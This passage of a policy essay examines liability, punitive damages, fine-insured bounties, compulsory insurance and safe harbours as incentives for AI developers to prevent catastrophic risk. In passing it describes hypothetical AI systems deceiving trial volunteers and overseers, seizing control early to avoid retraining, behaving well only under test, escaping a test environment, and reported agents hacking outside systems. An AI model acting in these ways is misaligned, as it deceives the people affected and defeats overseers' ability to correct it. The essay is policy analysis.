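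However, the gap between what the company pays and what the victim keeps would encourage settlements that leave the fund with nothing. Suppose a volunteer in the drug trial could keep only $1 million of the $20.1 million award. If the company offers her $3 million to settle, she gains $2 million and the company saves $17.1 million. Hanson's bounty hunters face the same temptation, but settling a civil suit is normal and legal. A legislature could require a court and a public official to approve settlements, as the False Claims Act does when a relator wants to drop a case.

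### If there are no near misses

Both proposals depend on some smaller failure reaching court before a catastrophe. Filan raised an objection to this with Weil, which was that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. There would then be no smaller harm for a victim to sue over.

This problem does not appear in the drug trial example because the example starts after the near miss has happened. If, at deployment, there was only a 10 per cent chance of any such failure, an award of $2 billion would cost the company $200 million on average, a tenth of the $2 billion risk it created. For the average to reach $2 billion, the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil's formula gives that figure if T is the harm expected in advance, which is a tenth of $10 million, but not if the jury uses the harm that actually happened, as he suggests in practice.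 If the chance of a near miss was 1 per cent, the award would have to be $200 billion. So the rarer near misses are, the more likely it is that the company cannot pay for them either.

Weil concedes that liability works badly if developers and their insurers can be confident that near misses won't happen. But he argues that there don't have to be many near misses, as long as each system has a high chance of failing in a smaller way before it fails catastrophically. If the law is clear in advance, the expectation of paying damages may be enough to make companies careful, and ideally no court would ever award them.

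Weil also gives reasons to expect near misses. A system whose goals extend no further than its current task may do nothing to avoid getting caught afterwards. Another may try to take control too early because it expects its developers to retrain it and change its goals. Even if a particular system would give no warning, a slightly different one might, and a developer can't be sure beforehand which kind it has built. Weil admits that he doesn't know how common such cases will be, and that other policies would have to deal with dangers that give no warning.

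Events in 2026 partly support his view. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) mentions reports of AI agents departing from human instructions and hacking outside systems. Some alarming failures therefore occur while people can still stop them, but they provide little evidence about systems capable enough to avoid detection.

### Rewards for hiding the warning

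Developers can also respond to liability by suppressing the warning signs. A company could train its system not to deceive volunteers in drug trials without removing its general tendency to deceive. Weil's formula partly addresses this. If the training cuts the number of injured people from 100 to 50, the company saves $5 million in ordinary compensation, but the punitive award for each remaining victim rises from $20 million to $40 million. The company still owes $2 billion in punitive damages unless it also reduces the catastrophic risk. But if it prevents every visible injury, it owes nothing, no matter how dangerous the system remains. Weil acknowledges that his scheme could fail this way.

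Ramakrishnan also argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to discover the dangers of their own systems. Under Weil's scheme, the best evidence about U might be a developer's own test results, so a developer would have a reason not to run the tests. Holding developers to what they should have known helps only if the plaintiffs can show what a careful company would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that relying on liability alone is in some respects perverse, and that government bodies or independent experts need to check how developers investigate risks.

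Courts would also fail to hold the right company liable for some harms. In a hypothetical example from Weil, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by taking less care and releasing a system that hurts someone. The victim could perhaps sue OpenAI, but not Meta. A developer might also escape a judgment by operating in a country that doesn't enforce it.

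Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI risk, accepts much of this criticism but still favours foom liability. He guesses that it would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive, since no company can compensate for extinction. He would require the most ambitious AI laboratories worldwide to have cover for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

He worries more about an overconfident company than about one that knows it might kill everyone. Such a company might train a system that he thinks has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, while an insurer sees a 5 per cent chance that it starts a minor war. Even without sharing his fears, the insurer would have reason to charge a great deal, because a 5 per cent chance of a full claim on $100 billion of cover would cost it $5 billion on average.

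McCluskey supports the policy but expects little from it. He thinks the most likely outcome, at 55 per cent, is a restriction that clever start-ups find ways around. He gives 20 per cent to companies going ahead at full speed anyway, and 10 per cent to the outcome he hopes for, a delay of a year or two and more research on safety. Overall, he sees a 5 per cent chance of an important safety benefit, which he thinks is well worth having given the stakes. These figures are one person's guesses.

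### The case for improving negligence

Weil wrote his 2024 article partly in reply to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who saw a smaller role for tort law. In his own article, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the best basis for the lawsuits that do happen. A developer doesn't receive all the benefits of a useful model, so if it must pay for all the harm, it may withhold functions that do more good than harm. For example, a tool that finds software flaws could help many more defenders than attackers. Under negligence, a court can take those benefits into account.

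He proposes two changes to make negligence claims easier to bring. First, if a model does something closely analogous to a serious wrong by a human, the jury could infer without further proof that its developer was careless. The deception in the drug trial would be enough to get the plaintiffs' case to a jury. Second, developers would owe a duty of care for some financial and emotional injuries that existing law doesn't cover. At present, if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, it's possible that nobody is liable.

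Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than excuse developers from paying for harm. He also argues that strict liability gives a company a reason to look for new precautions, whereas under negligence it can stop once it has taken the established ones. That matters for a technology whose established precautions are inadequate. But Ramakrishnan's first change would remove much of the difficulty of proof, and for catastrophic risk it matters more whether the court can award punitive damages. In the drug trial, punitive damages raise the total from $10 million to $2.01 billion.

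### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union has already done more to remove the need to prove carelessness. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defective system injures someone, the manufacturer must pay even if it was careful. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned. But a company can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and AI developers may be tempted to use this defence. The directive only compensates people for their losses, so it doesn't make companies pay for catastrophes that might have happened.

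A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Two newer proposals address harm to people who may never have used the AI system. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. State and federal attorneys general could also sue to stop attempted hacking without waiting for damage. *Democrat rolls out AI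 liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released as a draft in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

Senate negotiators were discussing a measure that would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of those risks. Weil wants any such statute to preserve tort claims explicitly, because judges sometimes interpret federal regulation as replacing them.

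EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who will control Congress from January 2027, plan to address AI liability. The president has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation and can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore calls the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

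California already bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and it lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed allowing similar lawsuits for children, and the Michigan bill would allow punitive damages. These measures are mainly a response to suicides and other harms that families blame on chatbots, and none of them bases damages on the risk of a wider catastrophe.

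### The chatbot lawsuits

The best-known case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a Florida mother blamed a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case and let claims that treated the chatbot as a defective product go ahead. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases in several states, so no jury decided whether the companies were liable.

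OpenAI faces a growing number of suits. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to any harm. In another case, a former technology worker killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside a state case brought for his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide who was to blame.

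In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly gave her for stopping her medication, as City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports. OpenAI says it has since withdrawn the model involved from ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of these cases.

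Most of these suits would bring little in punitive damages under Weil's formula, because better medical advice does little to prevent a catastrophe. The suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University might bring more. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in its conversations with the accused gunman. If she is right, the same weakness could lead it to miss a user planning a biological attack. A court would have to decide how far a precaution against shootings would also protect against biological attacks, and whether the company could reasonably have prevented either.

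### Waiting for a victim

Suppose the drug company's own test shows in March that its system deceives its overseers, and the company deploys it anyway in April. Until the system injures someone, nobody can claim damages under either Weil's proposal or Hanson's. If the trial happens to go well, the company pays nothing for the risk it took. Under a fine-insured bounty, a hunter with the test result could bring a case in April, and the fine would be the same whether or not anyone was hurt.

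But if no law banned deploying a system that had failed such a test, the hunter would have no case, though the injured volunteers could still sue. Liability can therefore cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but only after they have harmed someone, and only if the company can still pay.

Liability also depends on victims knowing what happened to them. A volunteer who never learns that an AI system lied to her will probably blame the drug. An employee who has read the system's logs knows about the lie, but tort law doesn't reward employees for reporting it.

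## Compulsory insurance and insurers as monitors

Fine-insured bounties and strict liability both rely on insurers to pay what offenders and developers cannot. Insurers also have a reason to monitor their clients, because they save money whenever they prevent a violation or an accident. Scholars disagree about how well insurers monitor clients, and few insurers now want to cover the largest AI risks.

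### How an insurer can reduce risk

Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of cover, and its insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 2 per cent a year. Claims will cost $20 million a year on average, so the premium has to be at least that much. A security system costing $4 million a year would halve the chance of a claim. If the insurer can verify that the system works, it can cut the premium by up to $10 million a year, and the developer gains up to $6 million a year by installing it.

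Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists several other tools. An insurer can make the client bear part of each loss, inspect the client during the policy, require particular precautions before it offers cover, or refuse to pay if the client broke the terms. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, but the company did not fund this research.

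If insurance is compulsory, insurers can veto a developer by refusing cover, because a developer that nobody will insure cannot legally operate. An insurer's refusal to pay a claim also becomes a problem, since it leaves the victim or the bounty hunter with nothing. A compulsory scheme would therefore have to make the insurer pay first and recover the money from the client afterwards.

### What weakens the incentive

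If the insurer can't tell whether the security system works, it charges $20 million either way, and the developer saves $4 million by not installing it. This is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else will pay.

Adverse selection arises when clients know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Suppose ten developers look alike, but each year five have a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion claim and five have a 5 per cent chance. If the insurer charged them all the average expected claim, each would pay $30 million. The lower-risk developers, whose expected claims are $10 million, might then drop their cover, and the price for the rest would rise to $50 million. A compulsory scheme keeps the lower-risk developers in, but each overpays by $20 million a year. Extinction Bounties suggests that clients could show they are lower risk by sharing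 their access logs, which would make the insurer more suspicious of those who refused.

Insurers also depend on their clients' losses happening at different times. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a $1 million policy and a 1 per cent chance of a claim, expects about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same AI model, and the 1 per cent is the chance of a defect that makes them all claim together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and then $1 billion at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments.

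Finally, insurers have almost no history of AI losses, and claims involving last year's systems may not predict losses from newer ones. Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that people can deliberately attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor. Such testing should help insurers price the risk of fraud or data leaks, but it would help less with a system that behaves well only while it is being tested.

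### Fire, cars and aircraft

Trout's case for insurers as private regulators rests heavily on history. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, starts with the fire insurance mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment. An owner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of that protection. Similarly, an insurer covering every frontier developer would benefit from safety research that no single developer wants to pay for.

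American insurers founded a highway safety institute in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. Road deaths per mile fell by 90 per cent over the twentieth century. After states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Extinction Bounties gives aviation as another example, citing a 1968 paper by G. I. Whitehead Jr. for the claim that underwriters pushed airlines to adopt safer technology.

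These examples show that insurers sometimes work hard on safety, but it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement they caused. Roads and emergency medicine also got better, governments certified aircraft and licensed pilots, and employers who had to pay for injuries had a reason to prevent them whether or not they were insured.

The more specific evidence in Trout's 2025 article is mixed. American drivers who volunteered for monitoring by their insurers were already safer than average, and then became 30 per cent safer. Insurance seems to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increases small, routine pollution. Another study found that car insurance led to more traffic deaths through moral hazard.

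He concludes that insurers do best when they cover a few large clients against rare catastrophes, since one big policy justifies more scrutiny than thousands of small ones. Leading AI developers fit that description. Large companies that buy insurance for their directors also partly fit it, but researchers have found that those insurers often do little to prevent misconduct.

### The dispute over cyber insurance

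Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, think insurance against hacking is the best guide to AI insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand such insurance, hoping insurers would identify the best defences and reward companies for adopting them.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers mostly failed to monitor their clients' security effectively. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully say that it used a second login check even if it had forgotten to enable it on some old accounts. Because security was so hard to assess, most insurers set premiums by a client's revenue and industry, so their clients paid no less after improving their security. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, since AI systems are even harder to assess.

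Trout responds that cyber insurers paid out 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims in 2017, despite the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion. That share rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he blames on the pandemic and the sudden move to working from home. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. A low share shows that insurers charged enough to cover their losses, but Trout accepts that it is little evidence of how accurately they priced each client's risk.

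His stronger reply is that cyber insurers have changed. They now scan clients' systems continuously and have agreed on some precautions that every client must take. He also argues that even crude premiums do some good. A premium based on a company's size rises as the company expands, so it discourages excessive activity even if it doesn't reward care. For AI, such a premium might slow a race to deploy products widely, but it would do little about a small laboratory with no revenue and one dangerous model.

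Both sides agree that insurers can make it harder to learn from accidents. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers may avoid collecting details of an incident because plaintiffs could use them. Trout adds that insurers' lawyers sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was hacked. He wants transparency rules and liability without proof of fault, so that insurers gain more from preventing harm than from arguing about blame. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to directly require audits and incident reports.

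The two positions overlap. Trout (2024) had already said in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurance could not fully substitute for regulation, and Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators will struggle with the same ignorance as insurers. But a regulator can demand information from every company without risking the loss of a customer, as an insurer would.

### Nuclear power

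The main precedent for insuring a catastrophe is American nuclear power. In the industry's early years, utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved this by requiring cover but limiting how much the industry could owe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

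| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 participating reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

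If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the first three layers would pay about $16.3 billion. The victims would bear the other $83.7 billion unless Congress voted to help them.

The statute (OpenJurist's copy) requires operators of large reactors to carry the maximum insurance available from private sources, so the first layer depends on what insurers are willing to sell. The average premium for a site was about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3 per cent of the cover.

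Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident has used up the first. A utility in Texas could therefore owe $158 million per reactor for a meltdown in Pennsylvania, which gives it a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the charge is the same for every reactor of at least 100 megawatts, so a well-run plant gets no discount.

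The insurers do reward care in the first layer. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it considers riskier. A 1981 study inferred from its premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while the leading government report had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This is Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with little data.

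After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million then available. The industry pool, the scheme's most distinctive feature, is untested because no accident has drawn on it.

The pool would also be harder to reproduce for AI. If only five frontier developers shared the $15 billion that 95 reactors now cover, each would owe $3 billion. Payment would be due just after an AI disaster, when investors might be abandoning the whole industry. Utilities can keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, but a developer that depends on new investment might go bankrupt. Making developers set the money aside in advance would solve this but would tie up billions of dollars.

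### What insurers sell to AI companies

OpenAI reportedly can't buy more than about $300 million of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the think tank CSIS. That amount is less than the private insurance required for a single nuclear site. The paper also says that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

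Many companies that merely use AI have been better protected, often by accident. Their older policies do not mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for harm it causes. Insurers call this silent cover, and many are now trying to end it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has written three exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims from a general liability policy. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors or professional mistakes.

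CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80 per cent of such requests. LaPorte's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the insurers with approval. An insurer with approval need not use the exclusion, however, and in July 2026 even one of Verisk's authors didn't know how many had used it.

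Some insurers are instead offering AI cover. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening system that it evaluated itself. Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer also work in this market. The specialist products typically have limits of $25 million to $50 million per client.

Much of this cover is for businesses that use AI rather than those that build it. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a policy that Testudo planned to launch at the end of 2025. The policy excluded developers and vendors, and Testudo promised clients there would be no invasive audits. These terms may help sell insurance, but they are nearly the opposite of what a fine-insured bounty requires.

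Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if they pooled incident data and agreed on standards. They expect that covering the most extreme risks would require new institutions and government support.

### A mandate that insurers would have to notice

Requiring developers to buy insurance won't produce much monitoring if the required policy is small. Trout's 2025 article considers a mandate with a limit of about $100 million that lets insurers exclude whatever they like. He expects insurers to sell such policies readily, exclude catastrophes and wait to see what claims come in. The largest companies would use captives, insurers that they own and that have little reason to challenge them.

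He prefers a mandate that applies only to the few leading developers, names the catastrophes that insurers must cover, requires at least $2 billion of cover and bans captive insurers. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, at least 20 times the nuclear rate for each dollar of cover. He expects nobody to offer cover far above $500 million.

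Trout proposes that the developers form a mutual insurer, under the threat that the government will otherwise force insurers to cover them jointly at a higher price. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, and each member would have a reason to restrain the others. No single company would control the board, which would protect the mutual against one reckless member but not if all five underestimated the same danger.

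Insurance also probably won't work without liability, according to comments published as Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), since a company that owes nothing for a harm has nothing to insure. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) propose strict liability for some AI harms and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Insurers might then have to cover near misses, which raises a legal difficulty because some jurisdictions prohibit insurance against punitive damages.

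### Insuring against a fine

Many jurisdictions' courts will not enforce a policy that pays a criminal fine, and courts in some American states treat punitive damages the same way. In a leading case, *Northwestern National Casualty v. McNulty* (1962), a federal appeals court ruled that an insurer could not pay the punitive damages a drunk driver owed to a man he had injured. The court reasoned that the punishment would otherwise fall on the insurer and eventually on its other customers.

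Some legislatures have put the same idea into law. California's Insurance Code exempts insurers from paying for losses that a client causes wilfully, and separately forbids cover for fines in criminal cases. New Zealand bans insurance against fines for breaking its workplace safety law.

American states differ most over whether insurance can cover punitive damages. In 1964 Tennessee's supreme court let an insurer pay them because it doubted that banning such cover would deter drivers whom the criminal law had failed to deter. Florida lets an employer insure against punitive damages that it owes solely because of an employee's misconduct. A Virginia statute allows cover for punitive damages for injuries caused by negligence, even extreme negligence, but not for those caused by intentional acts.

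Weil's near-miss damages would often be easier to insure than fines for a forbidden training run. A developer could owe the damages without intending any harm, whereas somebody normally decides to start a forbidden run.

A fine-insured bounty law would therefore have to declare the insurance valid and override rules like California's on wilful acts. It would also have to make the insurer pay when the client had lied or broken the law on purpose. British car insurance has a precedent. In *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau*, also from 1964, a court let a man collect from the insurance industry's compensation fund after an uninsured driver deliberately injured him, even though the driver himself could never have claimed on a policy.

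If the insurer can then recover the fine from the client, the arrangement works more like a guarantee than like ordinary insurance. The offender still pays as much of the fine as he can afford, and the insurer covers only the rest, which answers most of the objection in *McNulty*. But full recovery would leave honest clients with little protection. A legislature could limit recovery to deliberate violations and have the insurer bear the fine when a client had misjudged an unclear rule.

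If only Arkansas passed the law, Massachusetts courts might refuse to enforce the insurance policy of a Massachusetts resident fined in Arkansas. Congress could override state insurance law, though it normally leaves insurance to the states.

### Who would insure a criminal?

Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* argues that insurers would mainly cover honest people, who worry about false accusations and rare accidents, and that reckless people would face unaffordable premiums. The site also predicts that insurers would quickly cover most of the population, and that bounty hunters would look closely at anyone whose insurer withdraws cover.

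The argument is convincing for littering. If a careful person has a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1,000 fine each year, the average cost is $1, and an insurer with a million such customers can predict its losses well.

AI offences are much harder to insure. If the law sets a clear limit on computation, almost nobody will exceed it by accident, so people planning to break the law may be among the keenest buyers of voluntary cover. If the law is deliberately vague, as the site prefers, honest researchers will want insurance, but the insurer will have to guess how a court would rule. Claims would also arrive together. With fines of $1 million per person per day, a laboratory with 100 staff would exhaust a $50 million policy in half a day and OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover in three days.

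A company's loss of insurance would be weak evidence of a violation for bounty hunters. Insurers are already excluding AI from policies across whole industries, so a hunter can't infer anything about a particular client from such an exclusion. An insurer that discovered a violation would also be liable for the period it had already covered, so alerting hunters could cost it the whole fine. It would do better to stay silent and decline to renew the policy when it expires.

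Even an insurer that never paid a hunter for silence might prefer hiding violations to preventing them. Suppose the fine is $50 million, a client has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the law, and a client that breaks it has a 50 per cent chance of being convicted. The insurer expects to pay $2.5 million. Better internal controls that halved the chance of a violation would save it $1.25 million. Advising the client to delete its logs every week would save as much if it halved the chance of conviction, and would cost almost nothing. Hanson's requirement that everyone keep private records for about ten years would block log deletion if insurers could not cover the fine for destroying records.

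## Safe harbours for developers and for outside researchers

In AI policy, "safe harbour" refers to two different arrangements. One shields developers from lawsuits or penalties if they meet a standard. The other shields outsiders who test AI systems in good faith, so that developers can't sue them or close their accounts.

### Freedom from other people's misuse

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud thousands of people, and the victims sue the company that built it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let the company avoid such lawsuits by accepting private oversight. The scheme is voluntary and works as follows:

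- A government commission licenses private bodies to set safety and security standards for AI developers.
- A developer that wants protection chooses one of these bodies, which certifies it and audits it every year.
- While certified, the developer owes no tort damages when somebody else misuses its models.
- The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws its certification.
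- The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

The shield covers only misuse by others. If a model escaped from the developer's own test environment and defrauded people, the victims could still sue the developer. Consumer protection and civil rights statutes would also still apply.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI needs similar treatment because it has so many uses. Because people use intelligence in almost everything they do, a court could regard nearly any misuse of AI as foreseeable. He also objects that judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first safety standards, one case at a time, and that only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims.

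The comparison is imperfect because a phone company can't easily stop its customers from planning a crime, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse and can monitor accounts for suspicious requests. Ball includes both safeguards in his own list of what developers should do. He disagrees with supporters of liability mainly about who should make developers do it.

### What the shield is worth

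A developer will pay for compliance only up to the value of the liability it avoids, plus whatever certification adds to its reputation. Suppose it expects misuse claims to cost $40 million a year, and certification costs $15 million, including the extra safeguards. Getting certified saves it $25 million. If certification cost $50 million instead, the developer would not seek it unless it brought in at least $10 million of extra business.

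Once the developer has joined, it has little reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose another safeguard would cost $2 million a year and prevent $10 million of harm to strangers. Without the shield, the safeguard could save the developer up to $10 million in damages, so it would probably be worth buying, but the shield removes that saving. A developer that ignores an obvious danger may still be liable under the exception for gross negligence, and the certifier can raise its standard later, but a developer that meets the current standard is not liable for ordinary carelessness.

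A safe harbour also gives developers too little incentive to prevent the largest harms, because it shields them only from damages they could actually pay. Liability has the same weakness, known as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that someone misuses a model to cause $1 trillion of damage, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $100 million a year, so it won't accept a standard that costs $1 billion a year to avoid that liability.

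Ball offers some weaker versions. The shield could cover only incidents below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, a court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victims showed otherwise, or the developer could lose the protection entirely. Removing the protection looks better for catastrophic risk, because developers would still have a reason to prevent the worst accidents, but it would also make the shield less valuable, so fewer developers would join. Someone would also have to estimate the damage before the lawsuit that would normally establish it, and Ball suggests a neutral third party.

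### When certifiers compete

Ball wants the commission to license several certifiers. Competition between them would discourage needless paperwork and let them try different methods, including automated monitoring by AI systems. A certifier could specialise, for example in models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

Developers may choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's main safeguard against this is collective punishment. If a lax certifier's client causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and all its other clients lose their shield too. This gives each developer a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

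How well this works depends on how long the clients go without protection after revocation. Suppose the shield is worth $40 million a year to a developer and a lenient certifier saves it $10 million a year. If revocation would leave the developer unprotected for a year, choosing the lenient certifier loses money on average when the yearly chance of revocation is above 25 per cent. If the developer could join another certifier within three months, revocation would cost it at most $10 million, so even certain revocation would do no more than cancel the saving.

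The commission may also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence. If three of the five leading developers shared a certifier, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once. A lenient certifier might therefore become safer from revocation as it attracted more clients. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, so it would do little about a certifier that was only slightly too lenient.

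His other safeguards concern conflicts of interest. Certifiers' staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies, and a statute could keep people who had recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards. These rules would help, but a certifier that depends on fees would still have to keep its clients. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an alternative proposed by Anthropic, in which evaluators would be paid from government money or a common pool so that none depended on a particular developer.

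### How California removed the shield

A version of the idea reached California's legislature in 2025 as SB 813. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom hoped to become a certifier.

The first version went well beyond what Ball proposed. It covered personal injury and property damage of any kind, whether or not anyone had misused the model, and it protected companies that used a certified system as well as the developer. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

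The shield also depended on whether the system was certified at the time of the injury, so removing the certifier because of the accident would not help the family's claim.

Consumer lawyers opposed the bill because of the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, saying that its terms were vague and that it excluded industry from the certifying bodies. Over the next 17 months, legislators removed almost everything that would have protected a defendant.

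| Version | Who oversees the certifiers | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| April 2025 amendments | Attorney General | A presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| June 2026 | A new state commission | No shield |
| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

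The presumption in the April 2025 amendments would already have been weak, because a plaintiff alleging negligence normally has to produce evidence of carelessness, and that evidence would have overcome the presumption.

The final text, which appears on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer grants immunity. In a case about harm caused by AI, the fact that someone audited the system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." A developer can therefore show a jury its audit as evidence of care. The consumer lawyers had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company met industry standards, so this adds very little. An audit could also help the plaintiff if it identified a problem that the developer then ignored.

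The law also leaves audits voluntary. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result, so a developer can't pay extra for a pass. The developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors.

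Without a safe harbour, a developer's main reason to commission an audit is to win the trust of customers, government buyers and perhaps insurers. Insurers' trust could matter because they reward care only when they can observe it. But a developer with something to hide can decline to be audited.

Other legislators have chosen to require audits instead of rewarding them. Illinois's SB 315 makes large frontier developers hire outside auditors every year, and a federal draft from June 2026 would require checks twice a year by licensed organisations. Legislators don't need to offer developers anything in return for a mandatory audit, so victims keep their right to sue and developers keep a reason to exceed the standard. The auditors might still compete by being lenient, because the developer would choose and pay them.

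### Immunity in return for information

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, is a U.S. Senate bill that would give AI developers immunity from civil liability in exchange for disclosure. The immunity would cover errors a product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. Before releasing the product, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the training data, tests, intended uses and known limits, and a model specification, which sets out the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer would also have to give professionals clear guidance on how the product can fail.

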